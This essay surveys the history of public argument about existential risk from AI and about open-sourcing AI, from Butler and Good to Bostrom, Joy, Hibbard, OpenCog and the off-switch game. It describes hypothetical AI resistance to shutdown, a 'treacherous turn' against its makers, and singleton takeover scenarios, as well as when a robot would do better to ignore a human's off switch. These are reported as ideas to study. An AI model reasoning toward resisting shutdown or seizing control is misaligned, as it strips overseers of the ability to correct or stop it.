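# How the public argued about existential risk from AI, and the proposal to make AI open source

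## The risk, the people who argued about it, and the meanings of "open"

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that very capable machines will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Writers and scientists have raised it since 1863. From about 2000, entrepreneurs, scientists from outside AI, bloggers, and members of the public with no technical background took it up too, arguing over whether the danger was real and what to do about it. The best-known proposed remedy came in December 2015, when a new laboratory, OpenAI, promised to spread advanced AI so widely that nobody could use it to dominate others. The idea survives in the current dispute over whether companies should let anyone download their most capable models.

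The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he applied the term to outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The loss of potential must be permanent, so Bostrom left out a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A regime that nobody could ever overthrow would count. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that the boundary is still blurred, because philosophers can measure the loss in potential or in expected value, and the two measures can give different results. Under a tyranny that people could in principle overthrow but almost certainly never will, the potential remains but most of the expected value is lost.

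Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system about as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence is far more capable than the best humans at almost every such task. AGI is the harder term to define. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of Bostrom's later book, noted that a machine at least as good as a person at everything would look "very super-human" overall, since it would far exceed people at many things. Defining AGI by what an employer would pay for it works no better, because a microscope might already meet that definition. The control problem is how to make a very capable AI do what its designers intend.

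### Three fears

In public debate, people have often conflated three fears about AI. The first is loss of control, in which an AI pursues goals its designers did not intend and they cannot stop it. The second is misuse, in which the AI works as designed but someone uses it to do harm. The third is concentration of power, in which the AI also works as designed and its owner may obey the law, but whoever holds the most capable AI dominates everyone else.

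Distinguishing these risks matters because a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, a government that fears loss of control might confine advanced AI research to a single supervised laboratory. Without rivals, the staff could test slowly, but whoever directed them would have the only advanced AI in the world.

A company worried about misuse might keep its model on its own servers so that criminals cannot strip out the safeguards, but this also keeps outside safety researchers from examining it. According to Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?*, a newsletter essay in defence of open models, researchers who can examine a model's inner workings learn things they could not learn from a closed model. So a measure against misuse can slow down work on control. Giving the model to everybody is the obvious answer to concentration of power, but it also gives criminals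 access.

### How fast it might happen

People who agree that AI poses an existential risk often disagree about how fast its abilities would grow. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from modest to vastly superhuman ability within days, weeks or months. In a slow takeoff, this takes years or decades, and people use many intermediate systems in the meantime.

The argument for a hard takeoff rests on a feedback loop. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that does this work better than people can design a better machine, which can then design an even better one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the Berkeley nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that human-level AI might lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

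The speed of such a loop depends on how the design time changes from one generation to the next. Suppose the first machine needs a time T to design its successor, and each later generation needs r times as long as the one before. The total time is T + rT + r²T + …, which equals T/(1 − r) if r is below 1. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made an argument of this kind about processor speed in 1985. If speed doubles in two years, and the designers are themselves programs running on the new processors, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so the whole infinite series takes four years. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, r may be 1 or more. The sum then has no limit, and progress stays steady or slows down. Factories and experiments also don't speed up just because the designers think faster.

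The speed of takeoff directly affects the argument about openness. In a slow takeoff, many groups could have systems of similar strength and keep one another in check, but in a hard takeoff the first group to start might be too far ahead to catch before the others had the software running.

### From Butler to Bostrom

In June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He treated machinery as a new kingdom of life and concluded that people were breeding their own successors. He predicted that machines would keep humans roughly as humans keep horses and dogs, and would mostly treat them kindly because they would need people to build and repair them. Yet he demanded the destruction of every machine. It is hard to judge how much of this he meant, and two years later he wrote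 to the same paper describing machines as extensions of the human body. Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, cited Butler in a 1951 talk. Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in a timeline of early ideas about the risk. Historians disagree about how serious Turing was.

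In this early exchange, a specialist, Norbert Wiener, gave a serious warning to a complacent public. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had made his name with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) set out to refute "the man in the street", who believed that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it, and that people can therefore always step in. He pointed to programs that learned checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, beat the people who had written them. He worried that a fast machine may finish the damage before anyone understands what it is doing. It may also carry out an instruction literally, like a bottle factory set to maximum output that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles. If people cannot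 intervene in time, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, contributed the idea of a feedback loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He opened by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good argued that it would design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion", and that people would never need to invent anything again. The filmmaker James Barrat observes that people who quote this passage usually omit its condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat also reports that Good's former assistant remembered him changing his mind about the explosion.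 She recalled this after his death and wanted to look through his papers before saying more.

The fear that AI will concentrate power is nearly as old. Muehlhauser quotes a 1966 argument by a writer named Cade that any nation led by a superior machine would rise to world domination. Other powers would then have to submit or hand their own governments over to machines, until one supreme authority ruled the Earth. Cade was describing a race between developers with a single winner, half a century before OpenAI's founders proposed a way to avoid that outcome.

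Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these ideas into one long argument. He argued that a machine can be extremely capable and still pursue a goal that is worthless to people. Almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and to avoid being switched off. It may behave well while it is weak and turn on its makers once it is strong, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. If the takeoff is fast, the first project might gain a lead that nobody can close and become what he called a singleton, a single power that makes the decisions for the world. Muehlhauser, who used Bostrom's terms before the book came out, found forerunners of several of these ideas in novels, such as a treacherous turn in Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977). Bostrom thought the control problem might be hard enough to justify starting on it decades ahead, though he did not say that such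 machines were close.

### Who counts as a non-expert

In this argument, a non-expert is anyone without research experience in AI, regardless of their standing in other fields. A famous physicist and the founder of a rocket company both count as non-experts.

The line is open to dispute, because between 2000 and 2015 few AI researchers had studied existential risk either. Years of work on speech recognition, for example, gave a researcher little authority on what a superintelligence would do. The people who did write about the risk at length had varied backgrounds. On the title page of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), its publisher, MIRI, described Robin Hanson as an associate professor of economics and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI fellow, as "the foremost researcher" on recursive self-improvement, which is another name for Good's loop. An institute's praise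 for its own employee is weak evidence of standing, but few other organizations were in a position to confer any. Even less had been written about openness. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the question directly.

Still, some opinions deserve more weight than others, depending on the question. Engineers can test whether a given safeguard survives retraining, and an outsider's opinion about that can be shown to be wrong. But a historian or an economist may know more than an engineer about how governments would behave with a decisive advantage.

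### What "open" can mean

Bostrom described openness as a vector, meaning that a developer can be open to different degrees about its source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He remarked that even the most open laboratory could go further by putting always-on webcams and microphones in its offices. Public argument has mainly been about three things a developer can release.

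The first is research. A reader who downloads a paper learns how a method works and can try to repeat it, but does not get a working system. Repeating the work takes skill, time, data and, for a large model, a great deal of computing power, so, as Bostrom noted, the originator of an idea may have an effective monopoly for a time even after publishing it.

Open source code is software that anyone may read, run, change and pass on. Much of the internet runs on Linux, an operating system built this way. Richard Stallman, a founder of the free software movement, said that such software is free as in speech, not free as in beer, meaning that the freedom to change it mattered more than the price. The code is all a user needs for an ordinary program, but it is only part of an AI product. Someone who downloads the code used to train a model still needs the data and the machines to train it on.

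A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions or even trillions of numbers it acquires in training. A person who downloads open weights can run the model without asking permission, feed it private documents without sending them to another company, and be sure that it will not change overnight. That person can also retrain the model and remove its restrictions. Hyperdimensional grants that removing them takes some effort, but says to assume that some people will do it. The developer cannot recall the copies. However, weights do not reveal the training data, so nobody can rebuild the model from scratch with the weights alone, and most people cannot run the largest models at home. When GPT-4 was still the leading model, Hyperdimensional pointed out that most users of large open models rented them from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, where the law can require checks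 on who the customers are.

Companies often call releases of model weights "open source". Some researchers object that a model is not open source unless its developer also publishes the training data. "Open weights" is more exact, and it also distinguishes these releases from what "openness" meant in earlier arguments. The general definition of openness that Bostrom used in 2017 covers source code, platforms, algorithms and scientific insights, but does not mention weights. An argument from those years about publishing research may not apply to a model that people can download and use immediately.

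### Questions to put to each argument

Proposals as different as banning research and giving AI to everyone are easier to compare using the same four questions. Which harm is the proposal meant to prevent: loss of control, misuse or concentration of power? How would it prevent that harm? What must be true for it to work? What has happened since it was made? Nobody has yet built a superintelligence as defined above, so events so far cannot show whether any remedy would work against one. They can show whether people adopted a remedy and kept to it, and whether the smaller effects its supporters predicted occurred.

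Butler's letter is a short test case. In it, he warns of losing control to machines and proposes relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up a technology because its results would be too dangerous. This would leave no machines to take over, but only if everyone everywhere joined in and nobody started again. Butler gave no reason to expect either, and people went on building machines. He had answered this in advance by saying that if destroying the machines proved impossible, humanity was already enslaved. On those terms, both success and failure would prove him right, so no later event could have counted as evidence against him.

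## Two early proposals: give up the research, or do it in the open

In April 2000 Bill Joy revived the idea of relinquishment in *Wired*, a magazine that had spent most of the previous decade promoting digital technology. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and programs he had sent to other users as a graduate student had grown into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. Eight years later Bill Hibbard, who had also given away his software, proposed that AI designers publish their designs for anyone to study. Both men started from the fact that knowledge spreads, but Joy saw this as the danger, while Hibbard thought it offered protection.

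### Joy's argument

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, traced his alarm to a 1998 conversation in a hotel bar with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected people to become nearly immortal by merging with machines. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which quoted the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. In the quoted passage, Kaczynski imagined a world where machines do everything better than people. He argued that people would either let the machines make the decisions, and come to depend on them so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide, or keep control in the hands of a tiny elite that no longer needed anyone else's labour. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

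Loss of control and concentration of power both appear in the essay, but Joy's case for relinquishment rests mainly on misuse and accidents. He worried about three technologies: genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology, which means building machines molecule by molecule. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, the products of these technologies could copy themselves. If one machine built a copy of itself every hour, and its copies did the same, there would be more than 16 million machines after a day (2²⁴), provided that every copy found the materials and energy it needed.

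Joy thought that knowledge alone would be enough to do this. Building nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large facilities. He thought the new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities, and called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Knowledge is also harder to restrict than uranium, because anyone who has it can copy it. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, so competition would keep driving their development.

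Joy settled on relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. Some people proposed escaping into space, but most of humanity would stay behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Others proposed shields, such as the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler's idea of tiny machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, like an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself. The remaining option was to limit the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He knew that this went against a long tradition of open access to information, but he thought a clear danger of extinction was reason enough to re-examine the tradition.

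Joy cited as a precedent the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries. In his account, the Americans realized that these weapons took enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them, so continuing the work would endanger the United States itself. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Joy admitted that compliance would be harder to check for the new technologies, whose commercial and military uses are hard to separate. Inspectors would need unprecedented access to company laboratories and computer networks, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. Scientists would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and the courage to report colleagues who broke it.

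The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. The convention has no inspection system. This supports Joy's point that verification is the difficult part. Biological weapons also have almost no commercial value, so they should have been easier to give up than AI.

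Joy's forecasts have a mixed record. He thought that molecular assemblers, machines able to build almost anything atom by atom, were quite likely within 20 years, but 2020 passed without one. He also thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. His premise about knowledge is half right for AI. Training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, the kind of large facility he expected these technologies not to need, but anyone who has a trained model's weights can copy them. The AI systems that people now argue about are software, and Joy played down this kind of copying. He wrote that replication on computer networks was a nuisance that at worst took down a network, and he reserved his fear for things that replicate in the physical world.

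### Would society have stopped it anyway?

Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, noted in July that the essay was "getting a lot of buzz". One of the earliest replies, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), came from John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley. They accused Joy of tunnel vision, saying he could see the technology coming but not the governments, courts, protesters and customers who would change its course.

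They also thought futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. Their main example was nuclear power. In a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) recalled a physicist who in 1940 predicted household reactors and uranium-powered cars. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but protests, regulation, accidents and cost intervened, and the country ended up with about 100. They saw the same thing happening to genetically modified crops, which had looked unstoppable until boycotts and lawsuits began.

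Brown and Duguid argued that an organism needs a suitable environment to copy itself, and that a virus that kills too efficiently runs out of hosts. They said the first self-copying machines would be fragile and would work only in conditions their makers controlled. They compared Joy to Thomas Malthus, the economist who warned around 1800 that population would outrun food. Malthus assumed that population would double every 25 years, growing 256-fold in two centuries (2⁸), while food production would rise by only the original amount every 25 years, growing nine-fold. Population in fact grew about six-fold, and farming kept pace. Malthus's error did harm because it helped justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

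This is a good answer to the fear of runaway nanomachines, and that fear has faded. It helps less against a pathogen designed to spread among people. It helps even less against software, because people have built a worldwide environment for it out of networked computers and have every reason to keep them running.

Brown and Duguid's other examples do not all support the same conclusion. Society slowed nuclear power, which had cheaper rivals, but during the same decades the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads because each feared being without them. In 2001 Brown and Duguid quoted a supporter of genetically modified food who considered the industry dead, but farmers went on to plant more modified crops. Institutions seem to restrain a technology best when people can do without it. If governments and companies think they can't do without AI, the warheads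 are the closer comparison.

Brown and Duguid's claims about AI have held up worst. In 2000 they wrote that robots could not "learn in any significant way", and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. A year later they listed natural language processing among the things that always seem about to arrive. Programs now learn from vast amounts of text and converse fluently on almost any subject. Brown and Duguid had warned against assuming that the remaining steps were easy, but then assumed that they were very hard, and neither assumption was a basis for predicting when the steps would come.

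They wanted new institutions, built with as much energy as the technology itself, and they thought that a warning like Joy's could prevent the disaster it described by prompting people to act. That may well be true, but it makes their optimism hard to test. If disaster never arrives, society may have reacted in time or the danger may never have been real. They also gave no reason to think that institutions would be fast enough, and speed is most of the problem in a hard takeoff.

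### Giving up only the most dangerous parts

Kurzweil often defended Joy against people who thought the dangers impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that a college laboratory might one day make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, but he objected to giving up the research. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of many industries making things smaller, so no one could cancel it like a single project. The same research produced cancer treatments and weapons, and no country would accept what he called "economic suicide". If governments banned a broad field anyway, the work would move underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation, and only the least responsible people would have the expertise.

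The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), pointed out that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect. He thought voluntary relinquishment by six billion people was a fantasy, and that enforcing it would take a frightening degree of coercion. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that anyone could choose what to give up. In a passage excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he observed that people can't even agree whether cars have been good for society on balance. But Joy's proposal didn't require that kind of judgement, because a person can be unsure about cars and still be sure that nobody should release an engineered plague.

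Kurzweil's alternative was "fine-grained" relinquishment, giving up specific dangerous things while continuing with the rest of the field. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, under which researchers would not build machines able to replicate in a natural environment. He also liked a design called the Broadcast Architecture, in which a tiny machine must fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server. Whoever runs the server can stop the copying by withholding them. Nobody can do this with living cells, which carry their own DNA. Closed AI services resemble the Broadcast Architecture in one respect, because the company that runs the servers can cut a user off. A downloaded model is more like a living cell, because it can be run and copied without the company's servers.

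Joy and Kurzweil disagreed less than the titles of their essays suggest. Kurzweil thought Joy wanted to halt whole fields, but Joy wrote of "certain" technologies and never said exactly which. Kurzweil himself said they disagreed about how finely to draw the line between research to give up and research to continue. This line is harder to draw for AI. An inspector enforcing a rule against machines that replicate in the wild would know what to look for, but no equally clear property separates useful AI from dangerous AI.

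The Soviet weapons programme, which continued in secret after the ban, gives some support to Kurzweil's prediction about underground work. But a government broke the ban in that case, and terrorists gained no monopoly. Kurzweil also left out the ways secrecy hinders research. A hidden group can't hire openly, publish, or buy equipment without attracting notice, so a ban may slow dangerous work even where it fails to stop it. These difficulties matter most for technologies that need large facilities.

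Kurzweil offered computer viruses as a test case. People had once feared that these self-copying programs would destroy the networks they spread through, but defences were developed in response. He put the damage at well under a tenth of one percent of the benefit people got from computers, though he gave no source for the figure. Computer viruses do not usually kill anyone, and he thought this strengthened his point, because people would respond far more intensely to something deadly. People did later respond intensely to the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments closed borders, and companies produced vaccines within a year. Millions of people still died, and developing defences after a first attack is possible only if enough people survive it.

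Nobody put Joy's proposal into practice. That same year, the United States launched a national programme to fund nanotechnology, and AI research continued without restrictions like those he proposed.

### Hibbard's case for open designs

By 2008 a small group of researchers was trying to build AGI, and at AGI-08, the first conference on the subject, some of them discussed how to do it safely. Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he had written Vis5D, an early open source program for displaying scientific data in three dimensions. He expected superintelligent machines within the century, and thought they would do every job better than people, make their owners immensely rich, and leave everyone else without an income. His paper *Open Source AI* argues that stopping a small group from using AI to rule over everyone else is as important as preventing the conflict between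 AI and humanity that most people imagined.

Hibbard's argument starts from the relationship between agents and the people they represent. Voters rely on politicians, and shareholders on managers, to act for them in matters they can't follow in detail. Agents are sometimes corrupt, and the main protection is to let the people they represent see what they are doing. Hibbard argued that whoever builds superhuman AI is acting for all of humanity, whether or not they admit it, and would be intensely tempted to abuse the position. He concluded that the public should be able to see their work, including the design of the AI.

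The last step does not quite follow. Citizens can oversee an agent without having a copy of everything the agent handles, as when elected committees supervise nuclear arsenals without publishing the blueprints. Hibbard anticipated this comparison. He argued that nuclear and biological weapons can only kill and destroy, so the elites who hold the secrets would lose wealth and legitimacy if they used the weapons. An elite that used AI selfishly would grow richer and stronger, and could use the AI to prevent anyone else from building one. Secrecy would therefore be more dangerous with AI than with bombs. This is a strong argument against letting a small group keep AI to itself, but it does not show whether publication is safer than having outside inspectors check the work.

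Hibbard also had a technical reason for doing the research in the open. Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, hoped to design an AI with a proof that it would stay friendly to humans as it improved itself. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted to prove something only about its intentions. Hibbard thought this distinction failed because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world. If no proof was possible, he thought the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. Even if a proof was possible, publishing it would let others find any mistakes in it.

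Hibbard conceded that malicious or incompetent people might use an open design to build harmful AIs. He answered that benign and competent people should outcompete them, and that the AIs these people built should then hold the harmful ones in check. He expected there would be enough time for this. The public would get used to talking computers and household robots long before AI reached human level. After that, he thought, years or decades might pass before any intelligence explosion, because a mind has to learn by interacting with the world. He also thought democratic governments would win a race in which everyone had the same design, because they controlled more technological resources than any other institution.

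He was right that people would live with talking machines for years and that a political debate would follow. His expectation about governments has held up less well, because private companies have built the leading systems. That exposes a gap in the plan, because if everyone has the same design, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computers, and publishing the design doesn't give anyone more of them. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, still expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing. By then he said his goal was for public opinion to be overwhelmingly in favour of transparency and against secret, large-scale projects.

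Hibbard's experience releasing Vis5D had encouraged him. None of his fears came true, and the people who joined the project were generous and helpful. He called this evidence anecdotal. It is also limited because Vis5D offers criminals very little.

### OpenCog and the nine ways

At the same conference, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague David Hart presented OpenCog, an attempt to build AGI as an open source project. The contributor ferrouswheel (2009) described it in *Project details for OpenCog* as a common platform on which researchers could build and share AI programs, with the long-term aim of accelerating beneficial AGI. Different learning modules could read from and write to the AtomSpace, a central store of knowledge structured as a network of linked concepts. The developers used OpenCog to control characters in virtual worlds and meant to give it explicit goals that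 people could inspect.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012) explained the thinking behind the project in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They did not believe that anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI, so they looked for ways to improve the odds. They presented the view that open development was safer as an intuition rather than something they had proved, and gave reasons for and against it.

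Their first reason was distrust of "self-appointed elite groups", even well-meaning ones. Keeping AGI within such a group offers no reliable protection, because an outsider may seize it by force, someone may corrupt the leadership, or a member may defect with the work. They also cited Linus's law, a saying among open source programmers: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." A closed project has fewer critics, and outside theorists can't find flaws in a design they haven't seen.

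One objection to open development is that a terrorist group might copy the code and turn it into something terrible. Goertzel and Pitt replied that plenty of knowledge about dangerous technologies is already public and that terrorists make little use of it, apparently because people with the necessary engineering skill rarely join them. In the case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, lack of skill protected the public only in part. The cult had money and trained scientists, but its attempt to spread anthrax in 1993 harmed nobody because it had cultivated a harmless vaccine strain. Two years later its members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that they could not estimate how far terrorists' lack of skill would continue to protect the public. A capable AI might also supply the skill that such groups lack.

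Goertzel and Pitt thought it was hopeless to try to give up AGI research. They expected that some achievement would eventually convince the public that AGI was near, which they called an "AGI Sputnik" moment. Before then, nobody would accept a ban, because AI was already part of search engines, trading systems and military logistics. Afterwards, countries that banned AGI would fall behind those that did not. Nobody could say where useful AI ended and dangerous AGI began, and a workshop of a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise tests for progress toward AGI without reaching definite conclusions. A ban that some countries ignored might be worse than none, because the first AGI would then come from a government that cared less about ethics. Goertzel and Pitt also thought that monitoring would be next to impossible. That made sense when AGI looked like a clever program that a small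 team might write, but it is less convincing for systems that need huge data centres, which are hard to hide.

Several of the nine ways concern how to build and teach the machine: make it able to learn about ethics, teach it ethics in stages as one would a child, give it stable goals, and keep people closely involved while it improves itself. Others would connect it to the internet and to a wide range of people, so that it could learn human values from discussion between people who disagree. Most of this would work just as well in a closed laboratory. The link with openness is clearer in the proposal for a community of AGIs of similar strength, which could correct any member that began to go wrong. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that this would fail if one AGI went through a hard takeoff and left the rest behind.

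Their final suggestion was to develop AGI sooner. Computers keep getting faster, so the same program would advance more slowly today than in ten years. If speed doubles every two years, the program would run 32 times as fast by then, and researchers would have much less time to notice and fix mistakes. Starting early would let ethical theory keep up with the machines. The argument works only if early progress does not speed up hardware development, but success in AI has since drawn enormous investment into faster chips.

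Publishing AGI code could start a race between cautious and hasty developers, as a scenario from Goertzel and Pitt shows. They considered building an "AGI Nanny", a system with the power to watch over the world and hold back more advanced AI until people understood it well enough, though they acknowledged that it was hard to see how such a system could come to power ethically. They also imagined a cautious team building the Nanny while a hasty team tried to launch a self-improving AGI, with both using versions of the same public code.

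### The Singularity Institute's objection

The Singularity Institute, which became MIRI in 2013, was at first friendly with supporters of open AGI. Goertzel praised Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in years. Goertzel became the institute's director of research in 2007, and the institute co-founded OpenCog. By 2012, according to Goertzel and Pitt, the institute preferred closed development.

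In an October 2010 blog post, Goertzel explained where he disagreed with the institute. He called its view the "Scary Idea", meaning the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without first proving it safe will very probably cause human extinction. As he reconstructed the argument, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. The argument also held that human values are complicated and fragile, so a machine with roughly the right values might still drift into something terrible, and a hard takeoff would leave no time to correct it. Goertzel took the risks seriously but thought nobody had given a rigorous argument for so strong a conclusion. He added that engineers would build an AGI deliberately and raise it among people, rather than pick a mind at random.

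His point about random minds is fair, but the worry about fragile values remains, because a deliberate design can still be wrong in a way its designers do not notice. The value of open review also depends on who is right. Linus's law describes people running a program, seeing it fail, reporting the fault and fixing it. If the first serious failure is fatal, reviewers have to find every important mistake before anyone runs the program, and publishing the code lets someone impatient run it before they finish. People who accept the Scary Idea therefore have good reason to want secrecy, while those who expect early AGIs to fail in small, recoverable ways have good reason to want many reviewers.

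Experience with ordinary software only moderately supports the reviewers. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used open source program for protecting internet traffic. The faulty code had been public for about two years, so making code public doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. AI also changed after these proposals. OpenCog stored much of its knowledge in a form people could read, but it never became a leading system. The abilities of the systems that did take the lead are in their weights, so reading their code reveals little about how they will behave.

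Hibbard asked who would enforce strict constraints on AI, if they were needed to avoid disaster and the institute had no interest in politics. He thought the institute might intend to build a friendly AI that took control of the world before governments or richer competitors could react. To address the fear of a dictatorship, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI act on what all of humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, rather than on its makers' wishes. Even if that is possible, people outside a closed project could not check that its members had done it, so the public would have to trust a small group on the matter where Hibbard thought trust was most dangerous.

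### Two plans that need everyone's cooperation

By the end of 2014 there were enough proposals to fill a long review in a physics journal. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) divided them into actions society could take, external constraints on an AI, and ways of designing an AI to be safe from within. Relinquishment and open development both belong to the first group, because they govern who does the research and who sees it. Neither is a method for solving the control problem, although supporters of openness hoped that more people would then work on it.

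Joy's plan also depends on openness, because inspectors have to see inside laboratories to know that nobody is doing forbidden work. He wrote that the "substantial need here is for transparency". He wanted less published about how to build dangerous things and more revealed about who was building what. Hibbard wanted both kinds of information public. Someone could accept Hibbard's argument about corrupt agents and still prefer Joy's plan, which would let inspectors in but keep the designs unpublished.

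The plans also have opposite risks. If most developers give up AGI but one does not, that developer may end up with the only AGI in the world, the concentration of power that Hibbard feared. If everyone publishes, one malicious reader can use the research to cause the kind of destruction that Joy feared. Which outcome is worse depends on whether a single attacker with a powerful AI can do more damage than many defenders with the same AI can prevent. Joy thought destructive uses of nanotechnology were far easier to create than constructive ones, while Hibbard simply expected the defenders to win. Neither had evidence that settled the question for AI, and OpenAI's founders had little more when they bet on the defenders in 2015.

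## Everyday remedies: switch it off, give it rules, keep it a tool, merge with it

Joy's and Hibbard's plans both need most of the world to cooperate. Newcomers to the subject often suggest remedies that look easier and that a developer could start on without waiting for a treaty. These include fitting an off switch, giving the machine rules, building it so that it only gives advice, and connecting it to human brains so that people can keep up. They mainly address loss of control and do less to prevent misuse. Whoever controls a perfect off switch can still use the machine to do harm, and a machine that only gives advice can still advise a poisoner.

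### Switching it off

Turing mentioned switching machines off in 1951, around the time he predicted that they would take control. He said that even if people could keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled. The idea has some merit, because computers need electricity and nobody has to give them the fear of death that evolution gave animals.

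The standard objection is that a machine could try to avoid being switched off even if it didn't fear death. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, as Bostrom did later, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, put it this way: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley then looked for a design without this incentive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose only aim is to benefit a particular human, but which is unsure what would benefit her. When considering an action, the robot can act at once without asking her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or press the switch.

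Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot estimates a 0.6 probability that the action is worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20. If it acts at once, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it waits, and she knows which case is real, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so it can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Waiting is the best choice, even though the robot may be switched off. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it expects 10 either way and gains nothing by waiting.

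In general, if the action's unknown value is U, the robot gains E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) by waiting, where E means the expected value. This gain is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot gains because the human's decision gives it information about U. A lightning strike would also switch the robot off, but the robot would learn nothing from it about what the human wants.

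All this assumes a rational human, who presses the switch exactly when the action would be bad for her. Real people make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad for her, the value of waiting in the first example falls to 6 − 14e. The table shows how high e can get before the robot does better by ignoring her.

| What the robot believes | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait for a rational human | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
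|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.6, −20 with probability 0.4 | −2 | 0 | 6 | about 43% |
| +10 with probability 0.9, −20 with probability 0.1 | 7 | 0 | 9 | about 18% |
| +10 for certain | 10 | 0 | 10 | any error at all |

So the more confident the robot is, the more reliable the human has to be. Sometimes the robot would be right to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off. But an AI far more capable than people might see all of us as toddlers, and if it is overconfident, it will be wrong.

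Designers can't solve this by making the robot as doubtful as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. The original analysis assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of belief and error, and called those assumptions typically unrealistic.

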